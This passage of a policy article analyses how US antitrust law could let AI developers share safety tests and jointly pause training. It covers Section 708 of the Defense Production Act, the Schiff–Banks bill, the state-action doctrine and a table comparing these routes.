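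The agencies asked the public in February 2026 what should replace the guidelines, and the comment period closed in May. RAND and the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally opposes regulation, were among those that wanted guidance on cooperation over AI security. The International Center for Law and Economics proposed a safe harbour for research collaborations, with a threshold of 25% combined market share. Two small developers could use it, but the leading developers, whose cooperation matters most for safety, would probably exceed the threshold together.

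Felstead wants new guidelines with explicit safe harbours for AI safety research, so that the agencies would judge good-faith projects under the rule of reason. He also proposes amending the NCRPA to permit output restrictions that are demonstrably linked to reducing a risk. Companies would need a specific trigger, such as a newly discovered dangerous capability, and the process would have to be transparent, limited in time and open to review. Unlike guidance, this change would also bind private plaintiffs.

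The agencies had published no replacement by July. In September, Woodward said the Justice Department was considering guidance on AI safety, but it had apparently published none by early December. No frontier developer had announced a request for a business review letter either.

### How Section 708 works

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, at the start of the Korean War, to let the president direct industry towards military needs. Section 708 lets competitors make voluntary agreements to help provide for the national defence. It is the most complete American model of an agreement that the government supervises throughout.

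The president must first find that conditions may pose a direct threat to the national defence or to preparedness programmes. The president can delegate this power to a senior, Senate-confirmed official. That official must consult the Attorney General and the FTC chairman at least ten days before approaching companies, and needs the Attorney General's approval to begin. Companies can suggest an agreement, but they can't start the process.

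The companies and the government then develop the agreement together. A government official chairs the meetings, and the Justice Department and the FTC attend. The government must announce each meeting at least seven days ahead. Outsiders can submit their views and attend, unless the meeting deals with matters such as classified information or trade secrets. Even closed meetings require a full transcript, which must be sent to both agencies.

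The finished agreement needs two written decisions before it takes effect. The responsible official must certify that it is necessary and send a copy to Congress. The Attorney General, after consulting the FTC chairman, must find that its purpose could not reasonably be achieved by a less anticompetitive agreement or without any agreement, and must publish this finding. The agreement expires after five years unless the government renews it. While it is in force, the companies must keep records of what they do and let the agencies see them. The government can also change or end the agreement.

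In return, the companies receive a defence against civil and criminal antitrust cases under federal and state law. To use it, a company must prove that it followed the rules and that its conduct was within the scope of the agreement. The plaintiff can still defeat the defence by showing that the company acted for the purpose of violating antitrust law. The defence also covers steps taken to develop the agreement, so it could protect the "safety conversations" that Amodei had in mind, provided that the government was present.

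### The pandemic and the oil emergency

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used Section 708 in 2020, when hospitals were short of masks, gowns and other supplies. On 21 May it held a public meeting about a voluntary agreement, which took effect on 17 August. The agreement let manufacturers and distributors work out plans of action for particular kinds of supplies. For example, they could decide together which hospitals needed masks most, which might otherwise look like competitors dividing up customers.

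FEMA's agreement took almost three months from the first public meeting, even in a pandemic, and the detailed plans came later. The five distributors had a business review letter in early April, when the shortage was at its worst, though the letter offered less protection than the agreement.

A related law covers oil emergencies. After the Arab oil embargo of 1973, the United States and other countries founded the International Energy Agency (IEA) and agreed to share oil in a crisis. The sharing plan can take effect when supplies fall by at least 7%. It depends on oil companies moving cargoes between countries and telling each other where oil is available, information that competitors normally shouldn't share. Congress therefore gave American companies an antitrust defence for actions under an approved voluntary agreement, and required government supervision and records of their meetings.

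The oil agreement suggests a way to avoid the delay that FEMA faced. Governments and companies settled the rules before the emergency, so they could act once supplies fell far enough. Developers and the government could approve a safety agreement in advance and use it only when a model failed an agreed test. But a model's ability to attack a network is harder to measure than a fall in oil supply, and a developer can influence a capability test by choosing how much effort to put into it.

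### What Section 708 would need for AI

The government could probably make the required finding for some AI risks. Under the Defense Production Act, national defence includes homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. A model that can break into power companies' networks or help people make biological weapons plausibly threatens both. A finding based on a general worry that AI is improving too fast would be harder to justify, because the finding has to describe a direct threat.

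The Attorney General's finding would be harder to make. Agreements under Section 708 don't have to increase supply, but the government has mostly used them for that purpose, as with masks or ships for the military. An agreement to train fewer models would reduce supply. The Attorney General would have to explain why it wasn't enough for developers to share a test and make their own decisions. One possible reason is that each developer had refused to stop alone, but developers that wanted a cartel would also say that. The explanation would be stronger if a government laboratory had confirmed the danger and the pause applied only to models with the dangerous ability.

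The agreement should also give the government control of the trigger. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) could run the test and announce the result, so developers wouldn't have to send each other their scores. To keep a developer with weak safeguards from prolonging the pause by working slowly, the pause could end after 90 days unless CAISI found that the danger remained.

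Much of the discussion would have to be secret, since attackers might learn how to use the model from a public transcript. The government could still publish the threshold, the length of the pause and the Attorney General's reasons. It should invite customers and smaller developers to the open meetings and let people with security clearances represent them at the closed ones.

A political problem would remain. Officials who supervise an agreement can favour companies they like, and companies can offer them favours in return. Publishing the text and sending a copy to Congress makes such favours riskier but doesn't prevent them. The process also depends on an administration that wants the agreement, and the present one has shown little enthusiasm for even a narrower waiver.

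### The Schiff–Banks bill

The bill that Just Security supports would require much less of the government. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, before Amodei's essay. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would exempt two kinds of conduct from antitrust law. Companies could share information or help each other with a listed AI security risk. They could also agree to delay or limit the training, testing, release or use of AI to reduce such a risk.

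The listed risks include weapons of mass destruction, attacks on critical infrastructure, theft by certain foreign countries, and AI systems that people can no longer control. The bill also covers self-improving systems if their self-improvement creates a substantial risk of one of the other dangers. *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), from Sen. Adam Schiff's office, names Google and the Future of Life Institute among the bill's supporters and says companies could coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum or CAISI.

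Before a joint delay, the companies would have to notify the head of the Antitrust Division in writing, describing the specific risk and the scope of the restriction, but they wouldn't have to wait for an answer. If somebody sued, the companies would have to prove they had acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing the risk. Only an insubstantial part of their action could serve another purpose, so an internal email saying the delay would help a company catch up with a rival could ruin the defence.

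The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) from Sen. Adam Schiff's office says that price fixing, market allocation, boycotts and monopolisation would stay illegal. But the bill's clause listing these offences limits only the exemption for sharing information. The main protection against abuse of the exemption for joint delays is its exclusive-purpose requirement. Congress could fix this by applying the clause to both exemptions.

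The notice would be secret, and the government could use it only to decide whether to seek an injunction. The Attorney General could stop the companies if they failed to prove their purpose, or if their actions were likely to increase AI security risks overall. The bill provides no power to stop a sincere delay on the grounds that it harms customers far more than it improves safety, and it sets no date by which a delay must end.

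An earlier version, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), gave the agencies more control. Representative Bob Latta offered it in June. It also required notice to the FTC, and companies would have lost the exemption if either agency determined that they were "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts". The amendment protected the exchange of information for coordinating a delay, while the July bill explicitly protects agreements to delay.

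Just Security argues that the July bill's safeguards make abuse "highly unlikely". This seems right for exchanges of technical warnings, where companies must also limit how recipients use the information, but it is too optimistic about pauses. The companies could stop training the same day they notify the department. That speed would be valuable in an emergency, but customers might never learn why their models had stopped improving. Felstead's proposal for a transparent, time-limited process would suit pauses better.

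AIP's tracking page, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026), lists no action on the Senate bill after its introduction. In September an unnamed source told Bloomberg that the proposal had been added to the annual defence bill, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Congress had not finished the defence bill at the start of December. If the final text leaves out the exemption, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, which meets in January with Democrats in control of both houses.

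### One pause under every route

An example shows the differences. Suppose four developers agree on a test of whether a model can take over a simulated company network. They also agree that if any model succeeds in at least half its attempts, all four will stop training more capable models for 90 days while they develop safeguards.

Developers could also take the proposed pause to a state. Under the state-action doctrine, which the Supreme Court developed from a 1943 case, companies can escape federal antitrust liability if a state clearly adopts a policy of replacing competition and actively supervises what they do. California, for example, would have to pass a law authorising the pause and have its own officials review it. Certifying an auditor and leaving the rest to the developers wouldn't be enough.

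| Route | Protection for the shared test | Protection for the 90-day pause | Liability that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCRPA | Rule of reason, and single damages after notice | None | Injunctions and actual damages for the test; full liability for the pause |
| 2004 standards law | Rule of reason and single damages for a qualifying body | None | Full liability for the member companies |
| Business review letter | The Justice Department's stated intention not to sue | The same, if the department agrees, which is unlikely | Private and state suits, and a later change of mind by the department |
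| 2014 statement | Reassurance about sharing technical cyber threats | None | Private and state suits |
| CISA 2015 | An exemption for some threat information, while the law lasts | None | Full liability for anything outside cybersecurity |
| Joint request for a law | Protection for asking | Protection for asking, but not for pausing before the law passes | Full liability for a private agreement made in the meantime |
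| State-action doctrine | Immunity, if the state authorises and supervises the test | Immunity, if the state authorises and supervises the pause | Federal liability if supervision is too weak |
| Section 708 | A defence, if the agreement includes the test | A defence, if the government approves the pause | Full liability for conduct outside the agreement |
| Schiff–Banks bill, if enacted | An exemption for good-faith information and assistance | An exemption after notice | Full liability if the companies can't prove an exclusive safety purpose |

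The developers could combine some of these routes. They could begin work on the test under the NCRPA now and ask the Justice Department for a business review letter about the threshold. If the government then approved a pause under Section 708, the test would already exist, and the developers could focus their meetings on what happens when a model fails it.

None of these routes protects the developers in Europe. The European Commission could still investigate a pause that the US government had approved, so the developers would have to satisfy the Commission separately, preferably before the first model failed the test.
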